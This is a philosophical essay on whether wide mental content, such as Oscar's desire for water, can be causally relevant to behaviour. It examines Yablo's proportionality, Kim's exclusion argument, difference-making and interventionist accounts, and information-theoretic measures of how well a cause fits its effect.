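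Wide causation does not require action at a distance, however. Oscar's past encounters with water affected him through his eyes and throat, and the effects have lasted. The objection does show that these lasting effects are inside him, so if causing something means acting on it by contact, the internal state is the better candidate for the cause. Yablo relies instead on facts about what would have happened in other circumstances, and such facts can involve things that were not in contact with Oscar's arm. Whether they amount to causation depends on the older dispute over production and relevance, which the example of the friend does not settle.

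### Three ways a wide cause can fit better

So far Yablo has argued only that rival causes do not exclude wide ones. He now sketches three models of how a wide cause might fit an effect better than anything internal, which he calls unity, matching and tracking. He adds that the details will have to wait.

A cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto the roof. In "Propositional Objects", W. V. Quine observed that the cat could have had this desire in any of a vast range of physiological states, and that nobody could describe the range in manageable anatomical terms. The states are alike in that each counts as wanting to get onto that roof. If the cat had had the same desire but a different brain state, it would still have jumped, so the desire screens off the brain state.

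This example is incomplete as an argument about wide content because it compares the desire with a brain state, the rival in the threat from below. A narrow desire might unify the brain states equally well. Yablo's own example addresses this objection. He gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. One could attribute the anxiety to a narrow belief, such as that he is in a place with wine, baguettes and unfiltered cigarettes. But he would have been just as anxious if he had recognized Paris in some other way, and there are too many ways of recognizing it for any natural description of his internal states to cover them all.

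The example may not support wide content as well as it seems to. Suppose someone tells Yablo that he is in Lutetia, and he does not know that this is the Roman name for Paris. He now believes of Paris that he is in it, but he presumably feels fine. So among the beliefs that place him in Paris, only those that involve the concept he expresses with the word "Paris" make him anxious. A twin on another planet could have an internally identical concept, linked to the same memories and the same anxiety, but about a different city.

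Yablo could reply that we can pick out this concept only as his concept of *Paris*. Even if that is true of how we talk about it, something internal may still hold the beliefs together. They may all draw on one store of information in his memory, and the same link may connect that store to his fears.

To decide this, we would need to know what unifies a group of possible causes. Yablo appeals to naturalness, but Rubenstein (2024), in *Cohesive proportionality*, argues that naturalness is not enough to exclude disjunctive causes. He proposes a condition of cohesion, which he explains in terms of similarity between properties. On this approach, the unity model depends on which similarities count, because the cat's possible states differ widely in anatomy but are similar in what they are about. A skeptic will deny that similarity in what the states are about has anything to do with causes.

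Suppose Yablo wins a prize on a game show because his beliefs about snack food are largely correct. We could instead explain the win by listing his beliefs and the relevant facts: he believes that salty snacks make people thirsty, and they do; he believes that most people prefer regular soda to diet soda, and they do; and so on. But this list includes details that the win didn't depend on. Yablo would still have won if the host had asked other questions about snacks, or if the facts about salty food had been different and his beliefs had differed along with them. The prize depended on whether his beliefs matched the facts, whatever those facts were.

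An internal state could not replace this cause, because a duplicate with all the same beliefs would lose on a show where the facts about snacks were different. The example is therefore good evidence that facts outside a person can be part of the best explanation of what happens to that person. But it shows the relevance of truth, and does not show that the content of a belief has to be wide. Even if beliefs had only narrow contents, those contents could fit the surroundings well or badly, and contestants whose beliefs fitted well would win.

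In other cases a person's state has to track the surroundings as they change. In Yablo's example, he catches a ball that he saw a moment before. A more internal explanation would say that he had an experience as of a ball at a certain place, and that the ball was in fact there. The exact place is surplus detail, since he would still have caught the ball if it had been a little to the left and he had seen it there. This explanation also leaves out that someone who sees the ball is in a position to keep following it. A lucky hallucination might put the ball in the right place for an instant, but it would go wrong as soon as the ball moved on.

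Yablo takes a related example from Williamson. A miner keeps digging because he knows that there is gold in the mine. Suppose he only believed it, inferring it from a false report that there was gold at one particular spot. His belief that the mine contains gold might still be true, but he would probably give up when he dug at that spot and found nothing. His knowledge therefore explains his persistence better than true belief alone would.

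These examples are more convincing than the one about Paris, because seeing and knowing make a difference to what happens next. A defender of internal causes can still divide each example into an internal process and the surroundings that act on it. At each moment, light from the ball stimulates the eyes, and the brain adjusts the movement of the hand. Wedgwood (2006), in *The internal and external components of cognition*, grants that Williamson's arguments establish important points, but denies that they cast doubt on the idea that cognitive science should largely study internal processes. Yablo can accept such a study and say that the moment-by-moment account is true but contains far more detail than the catch required.

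The appeal to generality may create a problem, though. Drayson (2018), in *Extended minds and prime mental conditions*, compares Williamson's case for treating knowledge as a mental state with Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind hypothesis, on which a notebook can be part of someone's mind if the person uses it as a memory. She argues that both rest on the same appeal to more general explanations, so someone who accepts one on these grounds should, other things being equal, accept the other. Yablo's tracking model borrows from Williamson and makes a similar appeal. Philosophers who think minds stop at the skull may ask why his reasons for citing knowledge do not also apply to notebooks. He could answer that he is defending only a claim about causes, and that a cause does not have to be wholly mental.

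### Whether a thin desire is enough

Proportionality also requires a cause to contain enough for its effect. A thin desire is less likely to contain too much, but it may contain too little. If wanting water requires less of a person's internal state, there are more ways to want water that would not lead anyone to reach for a glass.

Dretske's comparison of thoughts with coins, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how both halves of the principle can cause problems. A vending machine accepts a quarter because of the coin's physical features, and it would accept a good counterfeit. But being a quarter depends on the coin's history, since a genuine one must come from a United States mint. This raises the question of whether the coin's being a quarter made the machine work.

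A bent quarter is still a quarter, so flatness is not part of being a quarter. In Yablo's terms, the property of being a quarter is thin in this respect. Having that property was not enough to work the machine, because a bent quarter would have jammed in the slot. Being a *flat* quarter was enough, but this thicker property includes the coin's flatness and other physical features, and a counterfeit with those features would have worked too. The thicker property is therefore screened off by its internal part.

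Oscar's desire for water may face the same difficulty. A chemist who wants H2O without knowing that it is water may ignore the glass, and so may a child who has only heard of water. If these people count as wanting water, then wanting water does not seem to be enough for reaching for the glass.

A desire can escape one half of the principle without failing the other, because the two halves concern different possible situations. The desire is thin if even one possible person, however unlike Oscar, wants water without being in Oscar's internal state. Whether the desire is enough depends on what *Oscar* would have done if he had wanted water without being in exactly that state. Most likely he would have thought of water in a slightly different but equally familiar way, and he would still have reached. The existence of the chemist does not change this. So relative to Oscar's exact narrow state,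 his desire can be both thin and enough.

But the principle requires a cause to screen off everything it is part of, and some cases are harder. Wanting water is part of a more specific state, wanting water in a way that one connects with the glass. If Oscar had wanted water but not in that way, he would not have reached. His desire for water therefore does not screen off the more specific state, so it is not enough.

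The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a similar worry about pain. Suppose a disembodied spirit could feel pain. Then being in pain is part of being in *embodied* pain. The spirit would not flinch, so pain is not enough for flinching, and Yablo's account would give the result he designed it to avoid. The review suggests that he might deny that embodied pain is a genuine determinate of pain. He could likewise deny that wanting water in a way one connects with the glass is a genuine way of wanting water.

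That denial is harder to defend in Oscar's case. Embodied pain looks like a philosopher's invention, but people have to connect what they want with what they see whenever they act on a desire. Yablo's later appeal to naturalness would let him say that Oscar's desire is relevant anyway, provided the more specific state is not more natural. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out a problem with applying this approach to events. Suppose a bridge collapsed only because a bolt snapped suddenly, and would have stood if the bolt had snapped gradually. A sudden snapping is presumably no more natural than a snapping, so we would have to call the snapping proportional to the collapse, even though the snapping was not enough for the collapse.

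A simpler repair is to include the connection in the cause. Oscar reached because he wanted water, believed there was water in the glass, and thought of water in the same way in both states. This is ordinarily enough for him to reach. But it includes a more general condition, that he wanted *something* he took to be in the glass. He would also have reached if he had wanted lemonade and taken the glass to hold lemonade. His twin meets the general condition too. So part of the repaired cause screens off the whole, and the strict principle excludes water from the cause, just as it excluded the coin's origin in a mint.

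The two halves of the principle do conflict, then, in the case of Oscar's arm movement. But the more general condition that the principle favors is still that Oscar wanted something and believed it was within reach, not a neural state or a piece of syntax. The reasoning gives no reason to replace desires and beliefs with something else, but it does suggest that the movement didn't require them to be about water in particular.

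Yablo can respond that the strict principle also rules out the hemlock as a cause, yet Socrates did die from drinking it, and Oscar may likewise have reached because he wanted water. The comparison is fair against anyone who applies the strict principle to desires but not to poisons. But another poison would have produced a different death, since in Plato's account Socrates lost the feeling in his feet first and the numbness spread upward. Replacing Oscar's desire for water with his twin's desire for twater, while leaving his insides as they are, would not change any detail of his arm's movement.

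## The causal exclusion argument and the replies open to each defense

Jaegwon Kim's causal exclusion argument develops the threat that lower-level physical causes pose to mental causation, so it does not depend on Twin Earth. A defender of wide content still has to answer it, because what a desire is about can hardly matter to behavior if desires never cause it.

### Kim's premises

Suppose someone claims that Oscar's desire for water caused his arm to move. In outline, Kim argues against the claim as follows.

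1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. So some neural state of Oscar's was sufficient for the movement of his arm.
2. Oscar's desire is distinct from this neural state, since a different neural state could have realized it.
3. People's actions do not regularly have two independent causes, each sufficient without the other, as a death does when two marksmen hit the victim at once.
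4. If a property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property causes that effect, unless the effect has two independent causes of this kind.
5. So Oscar's desire did not cause his arm to move.

Philosophers call premise 1 the causal closure of the physical and premise 4 the exclusion principle. According to Weslake's *Exclusion Excluded* (2024), anyone who believes in mental causes has to reject one of three claims: that mental properties are distinct from physical ones, that physical properties completely explain every event, and that a complete explanation rules out any other. Together, these claims imply that nothing has a mental cause.

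Crane (1992), in *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, rejects closure. He argues that closure is trivial if it is a definition of "physical", and that it rules out genuine biological causes if "physical" refers to the properties in the laws of physics. But the second objection seems to rely on premise 4, because a sufficient cause in physics does not by itself rule out a biological one.

Jackson and Pettit accept the first three premises. They also accept premise 4 if causing an effect means producing it, since Oscar's neural state, not his desire, produced the movement. They reject premise 4 if a cause is anything causally relevant. On their model the lower level has priority, since a desire is relevant only because some neural state is there to produce the action. But this priority does not make all higher-level properties equally irrelevant, as the example of the opaque, conductive ladder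 showed.

Wanting water and using a certain amount of oxygen are a similar pair of properties, both belonging to the neural activity that realizes Oscar's desire. He would still have reached for the glass if other neurons had realized the desire, but not if other activity, such as remembering a tune, had used the same amount of oxygen. Yet if a sufficient neural cause made every distinct property irrelevant, wanting water would be just as irrelevant to his reaching as using that much oxygen. A supporter of Kim needs a way to distinguish the two, and Kim's supervenient causation does not provide one.

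Yablo rejects premise 4 only for properties related as part and whole, and on his view the mental property is itself a cause.

### Causes as difference-makers

Another reply starts from a theory of causation. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, illustrate it with an experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded individual neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for particular targets. A computer program used these neurons' firing rates to predict, with 67.5 percent accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Since many different sequences of firing have the same average rate, an intention to reach for a certain piece of fruit has many possible realizers.

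By Kim's principle, the exact sequence of firing caused the monkey to reach, and the intention did not. List and Menzies think this gets things backwards. They hold that a property F causes a property G if F makes a difference to G, which requires two conditionals to be true:

- F is present □→ G is present
- F is absent □→ G is absent

For example, suppose that a drug cures an illness at any dose of at least 150 milligrams, and that a patient takes exactly 150 and recovers. Taking at least 150 milligrams made the difference, because both conditionals are true of it. The first conditional is false for taking more than 50, because a patient who took 100 would have stayed ill. The second is false for taking exactly 150, because without that exact dose the patient might have taken 200 and recovered anyway.

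The monkey's intention also passes both tests, since the monkey reaches for the fruit if it has the intention and doesn't if it lacks it. But if that exact sequence of neural firing had not occurred, a slightly different one would have realized the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached. So the intention caused the movement, even though the sequence was sufficient for the movement and distinct from the intention, and the sequence did not cause it. If causes are difference-makers, Kim's exclusion principle is false.

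The obvious repair is to replace sufficiency with causation in the exclusion principle. Weslake distinguishes the two versions in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*. On the revised version, two distinct properties never both cause the same effect if one supervenes on the other.

Let M be the intention, N the exact sequence that realizes it and B the reach, and suppose that M makes a difference to B. Then N □→ B is true, because N was actually present, so the nearest situations with N are among the nearest situations with M, and the monkey reaches in all of those. Whether N also makes a difference to B therefore depends on ¬N □→ ¬B. In the nearest situations without N, the monkey may lack the intention, in which case it does not reach, or it may have the intention with a different realizer. If it still reaches in any of these situations, ¬N □→ ¬B is false, so M causes B and N does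 not. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because a higher-level cause excludes its own realizer.

Exclusion can also run upwards, with a more specific property excluding a more general one. If someone has trained a pigeon to peck only at scarlet things, a chip's being scarlet, rather than its being red, makes a difference to whether the pigeon pecks, since the pigeon would ignore a crimson chip.

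The revised principle fails when the effect is sensitive to small changes in the realizer. Suppose a safe opens only when its dial is at exactly 40, and a careful owner has just set it there. If slips of her hand are too unlikely to count, the safe opens in all the nearest situations where the dial is in the forties and stays shut in the nearest situations where it is not. Being in the forties therefore makes a difference to whether the safe opens, and so counts as a cause. Being at exactly 40 also counts as a cause, because if the dial had not been at 40, it would most likely have been at 39 or 41, and the safe would have stayed shut.

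Whether a mental property excludes its realizer is therefore an empirical question about each system. List and Menzies think that it usually does, because people expect a causal claim to survive small changes in the circumstances. They borrow David Lewis's example of a letter that gets one candidate a job. The rival candidate moves to another city, where she meets her husband, and one of their descendants eventually dies. Without the letter, that descendant would never have lived or died, but hardly anyone would say that the letter caused the death, because the rival would not have met her husband if she had left a party a little earlier.

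This reply bears on premise 1, because if the exact neural sequence did not cause the reach, then some physical effects lack a physical cause at that level of detail. Menzies accepts this in *The Exclusion Problem, the Determination Relation, and Contrastive Causation*. He argues that the exclusion principle holds when stated in terms of difference-making, and that a physicalist should challenge closure instead. This challenge does not affect the version of premise 1 that Kim needs, because the neural sequence is still sufficient for the movement. A less exact physical property, such as the average firing rate, may also make a difference to the reach, just as the intention does.

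In 2017, Pettit compared the program model with the difference-making model. His definition of difference-making excludes the contraceptive pill as well as the ladder's green paint, since a man who takes the pill would not become pregnant without it either.

The models also differ in what they imply about realizers. On the program model, Oscar's desire and his neural state are both relevant to his reaching, because the desire ensures it and the neural state produces it. On List and Menzies's difference-making account, the exact neural state usually does not cause the reaching. This is surprising, since a neuroscientist who had traced the firings that led to a movement would think she had found a cause. The program model avoids this result, but only by giving the desire a different kind of relevance from the neural state, whereas on the difference-making account the desire is a cause in the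 same sense as anything else.

### Disks, bets and backup causes

Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that a realizer sometimes satisfies the second conditional. Scientists put two disks in a box, one crimson and one blue, and show one at random to Sophie, the pigeon who pecks at anything red. They draw the crimson one and she pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. So its being crimson satisfies the conditional, although the exact shade still seems unnecessary.

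List and Menzies could reply that the relevantly similar situations are those with the same bird, training and equipment, and that these include situations with disks of other shades, even if the box has none. But the test does not determine which situations are relevantly similar, so its result would depend on a separate choice. Or they could accept the verdict, as McDonald does for the factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips. Then, oddly, adding a pink disk to the box could stop the crimson from being a cause, even if nobody ever draws the pink one.

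The other objection concerns the first conditional. On Lewis's standard account, the actual situation is closer to itself than any other situation is, so "if F, then G" is automatically true whenever F and G both occur. The condition would then never rule out a cause for being too unspecific. To avoid this, List and Menzies count some other situations as equally close. Jäger replies that nothing settles how many. Suppose a woman waves for a taxi. If we count very few other situations, her intention to wave and her intention to wave *for a taxi* both cause what she does. If we count a few more, she waves to a friend in some of them, and only the more specific intention is a cause. If we count still more, a sudden weakness stops her from waving in some of them, and neither intention is a cause.

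People also don't seem to use conditionals in this way. Anna bets Beth that if she flicked a switch, the light would come on. She flicks it, and it does. Beth cannot refuse to pay on the ground that the bulb was loose and might easily have failed. This is a good argument about the word "if", but it does less damage to the theory of causation, because List and Menzies first state their conditions in terms of relevantly similar situations, without such conditionals, and could keep to that version. They would still need to explain which situations are relevant, and they say only that this depends on context and on the science involved. Geneticists, for example, usually expect a genetic cause to have its effect across a range of environments.

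Jäger instead adapts Yablo's two proportionality conditions to Lewis's account, and lets only reasonably unified events screen off a more specific cause. As on Yablo's own principle, an event and a distinct event that necessitates it never both cause the same effect, so the revised exclusion principle is always true. But causes become very detailed, because the disk's being red is not enough for the peck. Sophie must also be able to move, the disk must be near enough to peck, and so on. Jäger accepts this and treats the result as a description of the whole cause, of which redness is a part.

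Backup causes are a problem for List and Menzies, as they were for Yablo's conditions. Suppose Suzy breaks a window with the only rock, and Billy would have thrown it if she had not. Her throw then made no difference to whether the window broke, but some child's throwing the rock did. By the reasoning that favored red over scarlet, some child's throwing the rock therefore excludes Suzy's throw as a cause, which is the wrong result.

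List and Menzies say they are setting such cases aside, and most counterfactual theories of causation need additions to handle them. They could also reply that Suzy's throw and Billy's are separate events, which could both have happened if there had been two rocks, whereas one chip cannot be both scarlet and crimson all over. That difference might justify holding Billy's inaction fixed when we ask about Suzy, without holding fixed that the chip is not crimson, but this would be an addition to their theory.

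Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, give another reason not to deny that realizers are causes. If only proportional causes are causes, then when we ask what effect the food's being scarlet had on the pigeon, the answer may be that it had none. They think it is more reasonable to answer that it made her peck, so they treat proportionality as a virtue of causal claims, not a condition of their truth. A defender of mental causation can agree, because refuting Kim's principle requires the intention to be a cause but does not require denying that the neurons are causes.

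The test may also be too easy to pass. Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, thinks some reply of this kind succeeds against the exclusion argument but leaves functionalists with another problem. She defines a "letter-maker" as anything in a state that her presence typically causes and that typically makes letters appear on her computer screen. Her cat Fang, standing on the "k" key, is a letter-maker, and if he had not been one, no "k" would have appeared. But his being a letter-maker did not make the "k" appear. Treating it as relevant in addition to the pressure of his paw counts one cause twice. If we also define a desire by its typical causes and effects, it seems to face the same problem.

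Jackson and Pettit can accept much of this, since they never claimed that such properties add anything to what their realizers produce. The worry is more serious for anyone who thinks difference-making is enough for causation.

### When the rival does not realize the desire

Nearly all of this debate concerns a mental state and a physical state sufficient for it. Weslake argues that philosophers have overlooked cases in which the physical state is not sufficient. Wide content provides such cases, since Oscar's desire does not supervene on the internal state he shares with his twin. The revised exclusion principle covers only pairs in which one property supervenes on the other, so it does not apply to Oscar's desire and his internal state.

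It does apply to Oscar's desire and its realizer, which is his internal state together with his past dealings with H2O. Without that exact combination, Oscar would most likely have had slightly different neurons firing, or have drunk one fewer glass of water last year. He would still have wanted water and reached for it. So the desire excludes its realizer, just as the monkey's intention excludes its own.

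We have to test the desire and the internal state separately. In the circumstances, Oscar reaches for the glass if he wants water. In the nearest situation where he does not want water, he is not thirsty and leaves the glass alone. Giving him his twin's history would be a far larger change than removing his thirst. So his desire for water passes both tests. His exact internal state fails the second, for the same reason the monkey's neural sequence does.

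Passing the test gives wide content only limited support, because a less exact internal state can pass too. Suppose Oscar also has a narrow desire for the clear liquid that quenches thirst. A drink would have removed both desires, so both make a difference to his reaching. Neither supervenes on the other, so neither excludes the other under the revised principle, and the test gives no reason to prefer the wide desire.

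The result also changes if we count Twin Earth as relevantly similar. Suppose that in half the towns of Oscar's country the pipes have always carried XYZ, that nobody can tell it from water, and that his parents tossed a coin to decide where to raise him. If we count the other result of the toss as a relevant possibility, then in some relevantly similar situations Oscar grows up wanting twater and still reaches for the glass. The second conditional is then false, so his desire for water does not cause him to reach, although his narrow desire still does.

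Stating the contrast, as Menzies does for causal claims in general, helps here. Oscar's wanting water rather than nothing to drink made a difference to whether he reached, but his wanting water rather than twater did not. People who say he reached because he wanted water normally have the first contrast in mind, while skeptics about wide content have the second in mind. The two claims are compatible, but the skeptic can object that only the second contrast isolates what is wide about the desire. In this respect, wanting water is like being crimson in the box that holds only one other disk, a blue one. It passes the test because the nearest alternative happens to differ in more than the feature in question.

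James Woodward's interventionist theory makes this complaint more precise. It holds that X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y while the other variables in a model stay fixed. Some philosophers have used this theory to defend the causal relevance of content. Rescorla does so in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, where he also rejects the widespread view that digital computation manipulates symbols based on their form alone.

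As Weslake explains, two variables belong in the same model only if it is possible to set them to every combination of their values. Pain and its neural realizer fail this condition if, as most physicalists think, nobody could have the neural state without the pain. So we cannot hold the neural state fixed and ask whether the pain makes a difference. But we can do this with Oscar's internal state and his desire, since all four combinations are possible.

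| | Wants water | Does not want water |
|---|---|---|
| Has Oscar's exact internal state | Oscar reaches | His twin reaches |
| Has a different internal state | Oscar, with slightly different neurons firing, reaches | Oscar, after a drink, does not reach |

If we hold the internal state fixed, we stay in the top row, and the arm moves whether or not the person wants water. The desire therefore makes no difference in a model that includes the internal state. It does make a difference in a smaller model that leaves out the internal state, as long as we remove the desire by giving Oscar a drink. On Weslake's reading of the theory, one such model is enough for causation. This standard seems too lenient, because it would also count a coin's value as a cause of the sound the coin makes when it falls. In a model that leaves out the coin's size, the value makes a difference to the sound as long as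 we change the value by swapping the coin for one of another denomination.

Eberhardt and colleagues have a stricter standard for choosing variables. Each value of a cause variable should have a definite effect, meaning that every way of realizing that value gives the effect the same probability. Not wanting water may have a definite effect on Oscar's reaching if we consider only ordinary people on Earth, but it does not if we include twins, because one person who does not want water sits still while a twin who does not want water reaches. We would then need a variable that groups Oscar with his twin.

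The table also matters for premise 3. List and Menzies deny that a mental state and its realizer overdetermine an action in the way two marksmen overdetermine a death, because we cannot sensibly ask what would have happened if the realizer had been present without the mental state. With wide content we can ask this, and the table shows the same pattern as the marksmen case, since the arm moves if either the desire or the internal state is present and stays still if both are absent. The cases are only partly alike, though, because each marksman fires his own bullet, whereas Oscar's desire never moves his arm without an internal state to do it. Systematic overdetermination is hard to believe because it would require a coincidence, and none is needed to explain why the desire and the internal state go together.

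Dualists face a similar difficulty, since on their view a person's brain state could have existed without the mental state that accompanies it. In *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?*, List and Stoljar (2017) argue that dualists have a plausible reply, because on one understanding of "distinct" they can deny the exclusion principle, and on another the argument is not persuasive. A defender of wide content might adapt this reply, but is in one way worse off. Many dualists hold that the brain state could occur without the mental state only if the laws of nature were different, whereas Oscar's internal state could occur without his desire if the lakes merely contained something else.

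### If causes must produce their effects

Kim would not regard any of this as a refutation. He wrote that mental causation involves production, "a stronger relation than mere counterfactual dependence". He can say that if the neurons produce the movement, it does not matter that slightly different neurons would have produced it too.

List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. Kim refers to Elizabeth Anscombe, who took production as basic. If it means being sufficient for an effect across a range of background conditions, then a man's contraceptive pill produces his not becoming pregnant. *Structural realism and the relationship between the special sciences and physics* also claims that productive causation rests on a defunct model of the physical world. These replies challenge Kim's position, but a concept can be useful before anyone has defined it, and most people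 can distinguish a push from a mere correlation.

Kim's supporters also have to say at which levels causal production occurs. Block (2003) asks in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* whether the exclusion argument would make all causation above fundamental physics an illusion. If it would, Oscar's neurons have no more causal power than his desire does, as Jackson and Pettit pointed out.

But someone who requires causes to produce their effects can reject wide content without the exclusion argument. Like Yablo, Crane separates the problem about physical causes from the problem about meaning, and he thinks only the second is genuine. That problem would remain even if premise 4 were false.

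Even so, a defender of production can allow that mental *events* are causes. Beebee argues that events can have effects even if their mental properties are causally irrelevant to those effects, and that these properties can still be useful and figure in non-redundant explanations. On this view, the event that was Oscar's desire for water moved his arm, but not in virtue of being about water. Jackson and Pettit can accept this if "in virtue of" means production. Yablo counts the wide state itself as a cause, so he has to reject the requirement that causes produce their effects.

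## Which effects favor wide causes and which favor internal ones

So far the question has nearly always been what moved Oscar's arm. But his desire for water also has other effects, such as putting H2O in his stomach and leaving less of it in the glass. According to the threat from within, his desire contains more than was needed to move his arm. That extra content may be needed to produce these other effects.

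The two kinds of effect are easier to compare if proportionality comes in degrees. James Woodward took the first step toward a graded version by adapting Yablo's requirement to his interventionist theory, and other philosophers have since restated the requirement in terms of information.

### Proportionality for variables

Woodward's theory relates variables instead of events. A variable is anything that can take at least two values, such as the color of a chip or whether someone is thirsty. Intervening on any of a great many variables could change a given effect, and Woodward uses proportionality to choose among these variables. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall 2016) examines his 2010 version of proportionality, which requires a pattern of dependence that gives accurate information about when each state of the effect will occur, and no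 other information. In practice, the values of the cause and the effect should pair off one to one.

Whether something is red corresponds one-to-one with whether Sophie the pigeon pecks at it, but its exact shade does not, because many shades lead to the same response. So the condition seems to favor the more general cause, redness, as Yablo wanted.

Franklin-Hall objects that we can easily construct a specific variable that does just as well, one whose only values are scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so these values also correspond to pecking and not pecking. We can do the same for any effect by taking the exact state that came before it and adding any one exact state that would have prevented it. Woodward's condition therefore gives us no reason to prefer redness.

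We could require the values of the cause to cover every possibility. Red and not red meet this requirement for colors, while scarlet and cyan leave other colors out. Franklin-Hall replies that the requirement goes too far in the other direction, since it favors the long list of everything that would make Sophie peck, including food and tickling.

Woodward has since revised his account. His *Proportionality* distinguishes two faults in causal claims, which are falsity (claiming a dependence that does not exist) and omission (leaving out one that does). "The scarlet color caused the peck" is not false, but it omits the fact that Sophie would also have pecked at crimson. Omission is a matter of degree, so a less proportional claim can still be true. This also answers an example of Shapiro and Sober's, in which a quantity Y equals 6 whether X is 3 or 22. If X is in fact 3, that may well have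 caused Y to be 6, even though Y would also have been 6 if X had been 22.

### Grouping states by what they lead to

*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* (2024) answers Franklin-Hall with the help of causal feature learning, a technique from machine learning. Its inventors wanted computers to discover which large-scale feature of an image causes a given behavior. For example, a self-driving car receives an array of pixels and stops, and the feature that made it stop is a red traffic light. The technique puts two detailed states in the same group if and only if setting either one would give every outcome y the same probability:

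x<sub>1</sub> ~ x<sub>2</sub> ⟺ p(y | do(x<sub>1</sub>)) = p(y | do(x<sub>2</sub>))

Here "do(x)" means intervening to bring about x. In Sophie's case the detailed states are hues, on a scale from 0 to 360 degrees. Every hue in the red range makes her peck and no other hue does, so the technique sorts the hues into red and not red.

Someone told to show Sophie something red could pick scarlet or crimson, but the result is the same either way. The 2024 paper calls such an effect determinate. An instruction to show her something colored has no determinate effect, because she pecks at some colors and not at others. On this account, the proportional variable is the most general one whose values all have determinate effects. Scarlet is a way of being red and cyan is a way of not being red, so red/not red is more general than scarlet/cyan, and its effects are determinate too. It is also more informative,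 because if the difference between red and not red determines whether Sophie pecks, so does the difference between scarlet and cyan, but the reverse does not follow.

This is a good answer to the problem of scarlet and cyan, but it works only once we decide which circumstances to consider. If someone might be tickling Sophie, showing her a blue chip no longer has a determinate effect, and the account favors the long list again. It favors redness only if we hold fixed that nobody is tickling her.

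Oscar's twin does not want water but reaches anyway, so once we count him, not wanting water has no determinate effect on reaching. Oscar and his twin both seek the clear, tasteless liquid. Seeking it has a determinate effect on reaching but not on getting water, because a seeker gets H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

### Measuring the fit in bits

Information theory lets us quantify these differences. The entropy of a variable is our uncertainty about its value, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits, since it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify the right one. The mutual information between two variables is the average amount by which learning one reduces our uncertainty about the other.

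To measure causes, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causal specificity*, turned to these tools. In the causal version of mutual information, someone sets the cause by intervention, so a correlation due to a common cause does not count. With a hat to mark the intervention, and H for entropy, the formula is:

I(Y; X̂) = H(Y) − H(Y | X̂)

Suppose that Sophie sees a scarlet, crimson, cyan or lime chip, each with equal probability. She pecks half the time, so our uncertainty about her pecking is 1 bit. Learning either the shade or just whether the chip is red removes all of that uncertainty, so each carries 1 bit about pecking. But the shade has 2 bits of entropy and redness has 1, so half of the information in the shade is irrelevant to whether she pecks.

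Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, turn this into a score for proportionality. They divide the mutual information by the joint entropy of cause and effect, which is our uncertainty about the two taken together. Redness gets the maximum score of 1, and the exact shade gets ½.

Gebharter and Eronen nevertheless conclude that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes are autonomous. They find specificity, which is how much control a cause gives over its effect, a more useful consideration. The pigeon example suggests why one might be cautious about proportionality. Anyone who knows the shade knows whether it is red, so redness can never carry more information about pecking than the shade does, and its only advantage is that it leaves out unneeded detail.

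Wide content differs from redness in this respect. Someone who knows everything about Oscar's internal state still does not know whether he wants water or twater. So his desire can carry information that his internal state lacks.

### Reaching for water and getting it

We can model the water case with two facts about a person. Let T mean that the person seeks the watery stuff, the clear, tasteless liquid in the local lakes and taps, and let E mean that this stuff is water. Suppose T and E are independent and each is true half the time. A person has the wide desire for water, W, if both are true, and is a twin who wants twater if only T is true. Everyone who seeks the watery stuff reaches for a glass of it and gets it, and nobody else does.

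Half of the people reach, so our uncertainty about reaching is 1 bit. Learning T removes all of it. Learning W removes less:

- A quarter of the people want water, and all of them reach, so no uncertainty about them remains.
- Among the other three quarters, one person in three reaches, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty.
- On average, ¾ × 0.918 = 0.689 bits remain, so W carries 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits about reaching.

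The result for getting water is different. A quarter of the people get water, so our initial uncertainty about whether a person gets it is 0.811 bits. Learning W removes all of that uncertainty, because the people who want water are exactly those who get it. Learning T removes only 0.311 bits, because half of those who seek the watery stuff get twater.

The figures also depend on which circumstances we consider:

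| What varies | Effect | Information from T | Information from W |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and E | Reaching | 1 bit | 0.311 bits |
| T and E | Getting water | 0.311 bits | 0.811 bits |
| T only (everyone lives on Earth) | Reaching | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| T only (everyone lives on Earth) | Getting water | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| E only (everyone seeks the watery stuff) | Reaching | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| E only (everyone seeks the watery stuff) | Getting water | 0 bits | 1 bit |

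If everyone lives on Earth, wanting water (the wide state) and seeking the watery stuff (the internal state) always go together, so each predicts both effects perfectly. People ordinarily explain actions in this situation. The Twin Earth thought experiment instead compares two people who both seek the watery stuff and varies only what the stuff is. Wide content is bound to look irrelevant to reaching in that comparison, but so is the internal state, because both people have it and both reach.

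In an intermediate case, where the watery stuff is water 99 percent of the time, W carries about 0.96 bits about reaching, nearly as much as T. Griffiths and colleagues point out, about specificity, that such a measure is not well defined until we say how probable the states of the cause are. So someone who calls wide content a poor fit for bare movement is assuming that twins are reasonably common among the relevant cases.

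The order of the candidates depends less on the details. If seekers succeed only 80 percent of the time, the information about getting water falls to 0.541 bits for W and 0.236 for T, but W is still ahead. The more important simplification is that everyone in the model who wants water also seeks the watery stuff, so the desire is thick in Yablo's sense. This leaves out people like the chemist who wants H2O and ignores the glass in front of him.

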